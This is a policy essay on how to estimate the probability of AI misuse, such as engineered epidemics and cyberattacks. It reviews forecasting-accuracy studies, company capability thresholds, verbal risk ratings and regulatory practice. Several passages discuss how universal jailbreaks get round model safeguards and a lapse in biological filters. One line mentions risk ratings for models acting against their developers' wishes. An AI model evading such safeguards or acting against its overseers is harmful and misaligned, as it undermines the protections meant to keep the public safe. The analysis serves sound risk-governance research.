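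Even the Canadian results provide little evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities. The analysts' scale had no value between zero and 10%, and the events they forecast were not rare, since roughly 40% or 60% of them happened. Mandel and Barnes showed they could improve the unit's calibration by making its forecasts more extreme, which included changing every 10% to zero. That worked for the unit's usual subjects, but an analyst of engineered epidemics who did the same would reduce the estimated risk to zero.

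### How much precision helps

Analysts who object to numbers often say that the extra precision is arbitrary. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of participants in each year.

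| Categories after rounding | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss of accuracy, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, such as "we judge" or its opposite | 31% | 562% |
| Three, such as low, medium and high | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven on the official US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because many of their scores were already close to zero. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 is a 200% loss, though both scores are excellent. Their median loss with three categories was still large, at 55%. For most forecasters, the loss from using seven categories was small.

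Estimates of catastrophic misuse are near the bottom of the probability scale, where the results were less consistent. Rounding forecasts into seven equal categories turned any forecast below about 14% into roughly 7%. This worsened superforecasters' scores on such forecasts by 32% on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5%, presumably because some of them had been too sure that nothing would happen. Precision near zero was therefore valuable mainly from forecasters who had already proved their skill.

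The study also does not show that even superforecasters can tell 0.3% from 1.5%. In a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each about nine percentage points wide. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed.

### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005), then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions about unconventional weapons to 132 security experts and got 85 replies. The table shows their average estimates, with medians in brackets.

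| Attack somewhere in the world | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

Lugar concluded that the combined risk was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned that nobody could calculate it simply by compounding the separate figures, because the risks were not independent. Yet compounding the medians as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, close to his figures.

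Oddly, the median estimate of the chance of a chemical attack was 15% for both periods. If this were one person's view, it would mean that the second five years added no risk.

In December 2009, months before the five-year period ended, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that the world had so far avoided the worst cases. The full ten years passed without a nuclear attack, a dirty bomb in a city or a biological attack with many deaths. It is harder to say whether a major chemical attack occurred. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and Lugar hadn't defined "major".

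The survey's estimate of a 70% combined chance of these attacks over ten years left a 30% chance that none would happen. If none did, that is good reason to trust the survey less, but it doesn't prove the experts wrong. A sceptic who had put the combined chance at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, so the result would favour the sceptic's estimate by three to one. Events clearly refuted only the people who had claimed certainty, such as the four who put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at 100%.

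Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. If none of the four kinds of attack in Lugar's survey happened within five years, the average estimates score 0.045, which is better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074. But the Canadians had harder questions, because about half of their events could have gone either way, while anyone can get a low score on rare events by giving low probabilities. On the same assumption, someone who had said 1% for each of Lugar's attacks would have scored 0.0001.

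The experts may also not have been neutral. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to Lugar's survey, including a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Carl Bialik argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar had chosen people whose opinions he respected, and none of them thought their country was spending too much to stop the spread of such weapons. This doesn't prove bias, since they may have been right about the spending. But specialists in AI misuse also benefit if their subject seems important, and people who work for AI companies may have the opposite interest.

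### A virology test that fell early

Experts can also underestimate how soon change will come. Williams and colleagues asked their biology specialists and forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This counts as one mistake rather than dozens because everyone answered the same question about the same technology. It was still serious, because the specialists linked this ability to a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic. A regulator that relied on their timing would have planned for the lower risk for at least five years too long.

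Some parts of an estimate are easier to check than others. People could compare the forecast of AI's ability with a test result almost at once. It is much harder to check whether that ability makes an epidemic five times as likely, and waiting for attacks is a very slow way to find out.

### Why quiet years settle so little

Suppose one specialist puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the first view and 98.5% on the second. Such a year therefore favours the first specialist by 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.0122 to one. If the risk stays the same each year, these ratios multiply, so *n* quiet years favour her by

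(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ

Ten years without an epidemic would favor the lower figure over the 1.5% figure by only 1.13 to one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would then be 53% confident in the lower one. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the ratio to reach ten to one.

A single epidemic would favour the 1.5% figure by five to one, enough to offset about 130 years without one. But a regulator wants to know the risk before an epidemic happens. The risk also won't stay the same for 190 years, or even ten, because developers release more capable models every few months.

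By contrast, a bank can collect data on 1,000 fraudulent emails in an afternoon. If 30 of them succeed, that result is more than 300 times as likely with a true success rate of 3% as with one of 1.5%.

Another weakness of the Brier score is that it barely penalizes forecasters for understating the chance of rare events. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.1% makes her expected score worse by only 0.00008. In most years, when the event doesn't happen, she will score better than a colleague who honestly reports 1%. An agency that rewarded its analysts for low scores over a few years would therefore encourage them to ignore catastrophes.

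Analysts can partly avoid this problem by forecasting events that happen sooner, such as the result of the next laboratory trial with novices or the number of arrests for seeking pathogens. An analyst who predicts twenty such results well has earned some trust. But her estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic still depends on how she combines those predictions, and nobody can score that step directly.

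### Numbers and the people who read them

A poorly tested estimate does more damage if readers mistake it for a measurement. US intelligence agencies have long given this risk as a reason to avoid numbers. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear. They gave 208 officials at the US National War College three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some officials, chosen at random, read probabilities in words, and the others read percentages, such as "65%" instead of "likely" and "80%" instead of "very likely". On seven-point scales, the officials then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. Another 199 people on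 a second military course rated only the hostage rescue, and 1,458 members of the public took the full test online.

People who read numbers were not readier to act or less interested in learning more, which counts against the idea that numbers create an illusion of rigour. Support for acting fell by 0.45 points online and 0.81 on the second military course. At the War College it fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. People who read numbers were also more willing to wait, by almost a full point on the second course.

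Part of the explanation may be that readers can take words to mean what they hope. Friedman and his co-authors on the 2018 tournament study describe how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

Using numbers made some forecasters less accurate. In a second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven verbal categories. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they gave more answers close to 0% or 100%. Scoring the verbal answers requires assigning a probability to each category, and the gap shrank to 8% or 6% under two other ways of assigning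 them. Among the more accurate half of the officials, there was no clear difference. Friedman later found no meaningful difference between words and numbers in a much larger sample, so the harm is probably small and limited to weaker forecasters.

These experiments address only part of the critics' complaint about misuse estimates. In the hostage scenario that Friedman and colleagues printed, the lowest percentage was 35%, and the lowest term on their verbal scale covered everything up to 14%. Participants didn't have to react to a figure like 1% a year or decide whether 1% is much worse than 0.1%. Both versions also told readers that the judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. Such warnings often disappear when a newspaper or a minister repeats a figure. The critics worry that readers will treat a 1% estimate from four specialists like one based on thousands of cases.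 To test that, researchers would have to vary the evidence behind the same number.

It is also unclear what extra caution would mean for AI. The officials became less willing to approve a risky operation. A regulator that reacted the same way might delay a model's release or a new restriction, depending on which it was asked to approve.

Press coverage of the Lugar survey shows a simpler way for numbers to mislead. Baxter and colleagues collected reactions to the survey, including a headline from Bellona, an environmental foundation, that gave a 70% chance of "a Nuclear terrorist Act" within ten years. Lugar's 70% covered all four kinds of attack, and his average for a nuclear attack was 29%. The Homeland Security Digital Library's blog turned chances of 30% to 40% into a "30 to 40 percent increase" in likelihood. These writers lost track of what the numbers referred to, rather than overrating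 the experts' rigour. Whoever publishes an estimate can make this mistake less likely by putting the event, the period and the comparison in the same sentence as the figure.

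## Capability thresholds and verbal ratings as substitutes

AI companies mostly avoid publishing a probability of misuse. They rely on capability thresholds instead, and describe the remaining risk in words such as "low". If this works, a company can protect the public without estimating how many people want to attack.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

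Anthropic begins with a threat scenario, which in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) is an individual or small group with limited resources who would probably need a model's help dozens of times over weeks or months. Nobody can test this directly without making a weapon, so Anthropic tests parts of the work. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is 2.53 times as high, which is below the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. Every plan still contained critical mistakes.

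Opus 4 was under the limit in this trial, but after considering all its tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it added them. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on customers who need the filters turned off, payments of up to $45,000 to people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes an obstacle to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6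 Sol, as High, then announced in 2026 that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

### Why companies test ability

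A company can test a model's abilities before releasing it and repeat the test on the next model, but it can't test people's intentions this way. Righetti's estimate of how many science graduates would try to start an epidemic could be ten times too high or too low, and no laboratory test can narrow that range. The result of an ability test, such as a model raising scores by a factor of 2.5, also doesn't change when attackers adapt. And because the company has written down its response in advance, it should find a worrying result harder to explain away.

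These are good reasons, but the measurements are less precise than the limits suggest. Anthropic gives the 63% score a margin of 13 points either way. If the 25% is exact, the improvement could be anything from 2.0 to 3.0 times, so the trial doesn't show whether the model is above or below 2.8. On two long virology tasks, however, later Claude models scored 0.89 and 0.91, above the limit of 0.8.

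Anthropic didn't repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February. It keeps such expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could decide which safeguards apply. It admits that good scores make it hard to tell how much a model would help a real attacker, because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and the tests are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

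Such tests are therefore better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at establishing one. If a model can't help with a task much easier than the attack, it probably can't help much with the attack. If it can help with the easier task, the test doesn't show whether it could help with the attack, and as models improve, more of them fall into this second group.

### Choosing the level

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to decide how much ability is too much, and that depends on how ability turns into harm. Google DeepMind makes this explicit by referring to expected harm, which already includes a probability.

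With the central values in Righetti's model, each extra 1% of science graduates who could make a virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, if nothing else changes. If a regulator will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk, the right threshold depends on how many graduates would try to make one.

| Graduates per million who would try in a year | Extra share of graduates able to make a virus at which the limit is reached |
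|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 0.03 (the value in Righetti's model) | 3.2% |
| 0.003 | 32% |
| 0.001 (the value in his appendix) | 96% |

This table still applies to a company that sets its threshold at 3% without mentioning attackers. We can't infer what the company believes about attackers from the threshold alone, since a stricter risk limit combined with a lower estimate of intent could give the same 3%. But the threshold keeps risk within a given limit only if the estimate of intent that goes with that limit is roughly right.

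When safeguards are cheap, a company can deal with this by setting the threshold low, much as Anthropic did when it applied safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that it had to. The exact threshold matters more when safeguards are expensive or block legitimate research.

Changes to a threshold also matter. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Until May 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepted in its August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but found that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording matches the threat of concern more closely.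 That may be true, since a good search engine could also "significantly help" attackers. But Anthropic hasn't said how much risk either version was meant to allow, so outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a bad description or decided to tolerate more risk.

### How much safeguarding is enough

When a company reaches a capability threshold, it has to add safeguards, but the threshold doesn't specify how good they must be. For known weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This sets a limit on probability without giving a number. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry without committing to it unconditionally, although it commits to keeping its present level of protection. OpenAI's standard, "sufficiently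 minimized", also lacks a number. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets round a model's safeguards for almost any question. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needed help throughout a long project would then be blocked on most days, but someone who could get everything in a single session would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. If one were available on one day in ten, and each day were independent, the chance of at least one such day in a 30-day month would be 96%.

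The same filter could stop most attackers or hardly any, depending on what they need from the model. Anthropic thinks long-term help matters far more, but says it can't be confident. By February it knew of no public jailbreak of this kind in more than six months, although fixing the ones its own testers found had taken longer than it hoped.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that no test of the model would reveal. The Next Web reports that for eleven months Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic's threshold had worked as intended, since the company had decided that these models needed filters. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse.

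### Who might attack

A capability threshold does not account for how many people want to misuse a model. Suppose the threshold is a 2.8-fold increase in an attack's chance of success, and a model stays just under it by raising that chance from 1% to 2.7%. If somebody tries once every ten years, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.1% to 0.27%. If there are three attempts a year, it rises from 3% to about 8%.

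Leaving out the attackers loses little when assessing an engineered epidemic, because analysts know so little about them, but for cybercrime it discards some of the best evidence available. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, AI more than doubled expected losses, although no single step became much easier. A threshold triggered only when a model can automate whole attacks could miss such an increase. The critique of OpenAI's framework raises the same concern, that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work.

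### Risk limits behind capability limits

Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then model how capabilities lead to harm. They identify the capability level at which risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back below. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to release a model. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

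In the table based on Righetti's model, which is a small version of this calculation, a tenfold error in the estimate of intent becomes a tenfold error in the threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform the threshold without determining it. They also warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Their method still has advantages over picking a capability level directly. Critics can see how much risk the company meant to accept and which assumption they would change, and they can argue about these before a model is ready for release.

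No major developer appears to have followed the whole procedure. OpenAI's framework gives figures for severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but sets no limit on its likelihood. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm without giving an amount. Anthropic's February report cites Righetti's study as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks materially more likely, but does not derive a threshold from it.

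*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) found the same gap across the industry. It scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

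A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas assessed, so companies have few good examples to copy in that area.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk estimates, and because they judged companies on what they had written, not on what they do. A company that says nothing about a numerical tolerance because it thinks the number would be fictitious will get a low mark, even if it has thought hard about the question. But it could give that reason in its framework and explain what it uses instead, as the EU's code of practice in effect asks signatories to do.

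### What "low" means

In February, Anthropic rated misuse risks in words, although it announced its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk". It called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. After finding the gap in its filters, it revised the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a summary for security specialists, lists two of the four ratings as having risen, neither above "low". People outside the company can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold.

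The Next Web reports that when Anthropic changed the other rating, for models that act against their developers' wishes, it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A higher rating can therefore mean either that the danger has grown or that the company trusts its own analysis less.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did include numbers for novel weapons, as described in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic estimated that each potential attacker had a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, and that each attempt had a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that such a weapon, once produced, would be used deliberately or accidentally at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each attacker.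 The report's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten attackers.

thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low, above all the chance that someone who had made such a weapon would use it or release it by accident. He also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. That objection matters most here, because a range that ignores the help can't show how much risk the company's models add.

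Even so, the numbers are more informative than the rating. In yearly terms, the range runs from 0.0005% to 0.2%, a factor of 400. It extends from far below to above the 0.1% at which the $5 billion safeguard in the earlier example would break even. A reader who saw only "low" couldn't know that the company's own figures didn't settle whether such a safeguard was worth its cost.

### Kent's serious possibility

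A verbal rating can hide disagreement about probability, even among the people who approved the wording. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

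Kent's remedy was to tie each phrase to a range of numbers. "Almost certainly not", for example, meant about 7%, give or take 5 points. But his scale doesn't distinguish a 1% annual chance of catastrophic misuse from a 0.01% chance, because both fall below its lowest range. A useful scale for such risks would have to go down by factors of ten, with one phrase for 0.1% to 1% a year, another for 0.01% to 0.1%, and so on.

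### Ratings that reverse the order

Many organisations combine two verbal ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Tony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

For example, in a simple grid, likelihood counts as high at 50% a year or more, and severity at $500 million or more. An attack is high risk if both are high, medium risk if only one is, and low risk if neither is.

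| Attack | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $100 million | Medium | $65 million |
| B | 35% | $400 million | Low | $140 million |
| C | 10% | $650 million | Medium | $65 million |

Attack B has the lowest rating, even though its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. Its likelihood and damage are both moderate, and the rating changes only when one of them crosses a boundary between cells. Cox showed that these errors are worst when the more damaging events are also less likely, and that a matrix can then do worse than ranking at random. Misuse resembles this case, since fraudulent emails are more likely than epidemics but do less damage. Adding rows and columns reduces the errors, but two attacks in the same cell can still differ greatly in expected loss.

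### Whether words are more honest

Defenders of verbal ratings reply that words suit weak evidence because they don't imply false precision. A figure of 0.2% encourages people to compare it with 0.3%, and no evidence about novel weapons could support that comparison. This is a fair criticism of point probabilities.

But readers can't tell from "low" that the evidence is weak, because people also use the word for risks they have measured thousands of times, such as a valve sticking. Anthropic's addition of "with substantial uncertainty" makes the weakness clear. A range of numbers would too, and it would also show how large the uncertainty is. The experiments on US officers gave little support to the fear that readers mistake numbers for rigour.

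Vague words also protect the people who use them, because nobody can check the calibration of "very low" unless somebody has fixed its meaning beforehand. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries very rarely set limits in purely verbal terms. Companies could keep the words but make them checkable by adding a range, such as "low, by which we mean between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade". Readers would find it hard to mistake that range for a precise measurement, and a government would learn from it that the company hasn't ruled out a 2% chance.

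## What regulators and courts ask for

In several industries, regulators expect a probability for accidents but accept something else for sabotage, such as a rating in words or a description of the attacker. The rules therefore give only limited support to defenders of numerical estimates, who say that regulators can't do without them.

### Probability in the EU code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Companies with the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Measure 3.4 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the gravest risks, requires companies to estimate both probability and severity, but they may do so in words. The measure's examples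 include a one-word score such as "moderate", "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", and a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

A company that writes "unlikely" satisfies Measure 3.4 without having to say what percentage it means. The people who approve the word may each have a different probability in mind, as with Sherman Kent's "serious possibility".

Under Measure 4.1, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must define tiers by what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its present model. It may add risk estimates to the tiers, including limits on probability, but it doesn't have to. It can use a different kind of criterion only for risks outside the code's own list, which includes the main kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

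The estimate still has some influence, because the company must take its risk analysis into account, justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. When setting the margin, it must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. That comes close to requiring calibration, but a company that has only used words such as "moderate" to describe risk has no record that anyone could score.

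The code requires a more precise forecast for timing. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Events can test such a forecast within a few years, as they did with the virology test.

European Commission officials have had little time to reject an estimate as too vague. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start demanding information, model access or model recalls.

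American state laws require even less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine them for not following it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving companies, and eventually judges, to decide how likely the harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable.

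### Nuclear plants and medical devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does use a numerical benchmark for accidents, which is that damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century. The NRC uses the benchmark as a guide when it judges safety measures, and a plant doesn't break the law just by exceeding it. Engineers can estimate the rate because pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to leave records.

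For sabotage, the NRC has instead required plants since 1977 to have a security plan against a "design basis threat", a description of how many attackers to expect, how well trained they are, and what weapons and tactics they can use. If the threat were six trained people with explosives and a truck, the operator would have to show that its guards and barriers could stop them, but nobody would have to estimate how often such an attack would happen.

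But officials still have to decide which attackers to include. Hall, in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describes how campaign groups and the State of New York challenged a revised version of the threat that left out attacks from the air. A regulator might leave out aircraft because it thinks such an attack is very unlikely, because the air force is supposed to deal with it, or because the protection would cost too much. The description of the attacker doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and capability thresholds for AI have the same weakness.

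The EU code uses a defined attacker in one place. Under Measure 6.1, a company must name the kinds of people its security is meant to keep from stealing the model, including outsiders and its own staff. Defining the attacker works better for theft than for misuse in general, because the company controls the building and computers a thief would have to get into but has much less control over what a customer does with an answer.

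The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction for medical devices. Manufacturers normally assess the probability that a fault will hurt a patient. For cyberattacks, the FDA accepts in its guidance that past data can't supply a probability, and it asks about exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could use a flaw. A flaw is highly exploitable if it lets anyone within radio range change the dose on an insulin pump without a password, but not if the attacker has to open the pump and solder a wire to it. A laboratory can test this, and the manufacturer can use the result to decide which flaw to fix first. The test doesn't measure how many people want to tamper with insulin pumps. That hardly matters for most flaws, because the manufacturer can repair the software without taking the pump away from the patient. An AI company would give up much more if it had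 to remove a general ability to write software because criminals also use it.

### Britain's scale for malicious attacks

The British government puts percentages on the likelihood of deliberate attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment.

The method, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), starts with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that officials still find plausible. For a flood or an accident, departments estimate its likelihood from data and models. For an attack, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the targets' vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage. Outside experts challenge the scores, and each score has a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines on either side of a dot.

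The percentage covers two years for attacks and five years for everything else. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly than other risks. That is a good reason for a shorter forecast, but the government plots both kinds of risk on the same scale. The table converts the bands into yearly chances, assuming the risk is the same each year.

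| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance of an attack | Yearly chance of an accident or natural hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13% | Over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |

An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident at the same point on the scale. The Record reported that an earlier edition gave a 1–5% chance to both a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack and a failure of the national electricity grid. The choice of period would have misled a minister who read the two as equally likely.

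Officials gave the large attack a range even though, according to the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, no large deliberate incident of this kind has ever happened in the UK. This answers critics who say that nobody can put a figure on an unprecedented attack, because it shows that a government can produce and use such a figure. It doesn't show that the figure is accurate, and several more years without an attack would barely test it.

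The bands are more useful for low probabilities than most verbal scales. British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" for anything up to 5%, and the register divides that range into three. But its lowest band has no lower limit, so an attack with a 0.05% chance per year gets the same score as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Many estimates for an engineered epidemic would fall in or near that band.

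The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) keeps the individual scores of its most sensitive risks secret by grouping the risks and publishing only each group's average. If a group contained two attacks with likelihood scores of 1 and 5, the published score would be 3. That suggests a chance of 1–5%, although the second attack has a chance of more than 25%. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the register publishes no likelihood for military attacks on the UK or its partners.

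AI misuse doesn't have its own rating on the scale. Under the 2026 guide, AI is a chronic risk, which officials assess by a separate method, and departments are asked to show how it affects events such as cyberattacks. The register therefore gives the probability of a cyberattack from any cause. That suits an emergency planner, who needs the same generators whether or not the attackers used a model. But somebody deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know how much the model adds to that probability, which the register doesn't show.

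### Diablo Canyon and the unquantifiable attack

American judges have had to decide whether an agency can ignore the risk of an attack because it can't calculate the probability. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 2001, the utility PG&E asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and others wanted the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site.

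The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the decision to grant a licence, that the risk couldn't be determined, that the law didn't require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. On determining the risk, it went further than most critics of numerical probabilities, claiming that "even qualitative assessment would be highly speculative".

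Judge Thomas (2006), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected all four reasons on behalf of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that calling the risk unquantifiable "misses the point". Officials don't need to know the chance of an attack to study how attackers might reach the fuel, what weapons they might use and how much radiation would escape. The NRC had already done this when it planned for its design basis threat. In a 1983 policy statement, it had listed sabotage among the events with little data for which experts could offer subjective probabilities or qualitative assessments.

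Thomas also held that the NRC hadn't shown that the risk was unquantifiable, but his reasons for this were weaker. He cited the agency's "top to bottom" security review, the government's terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorism. A security review can find a weak fence without establishing how likely an attack is, and a national alert level gives little information about the risk to one plant in California.

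He also used a version of the argument that decisions imply probabilities. The NRC was spending heavily on protection against terrorists, so he found it hard to accept that the agency considered an attack remote. The Justice Department answered in its Supreme Court brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* that guarding against a highly improbable event doesn't make the event any more likely. The break-even formula supports this answer, because a large enough loss can justify a precaution even when the probability is very small. But it doesn't support the NRC's claim that the subject wasn't worth studying.

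The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007. The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment, which Mothers for Peace also challenged. Thomas (2011) rejected that challenge in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*. The Ninth Circuit applied its 2006 rule again in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), about a Navy site in San Diego, and found that the Navy had considered terrorism adequately. In the Ninth Circuit, an agency therefore has to examine a possible attack, but it can satisfy the court without giving a probability.

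### New Jersey's aircraft

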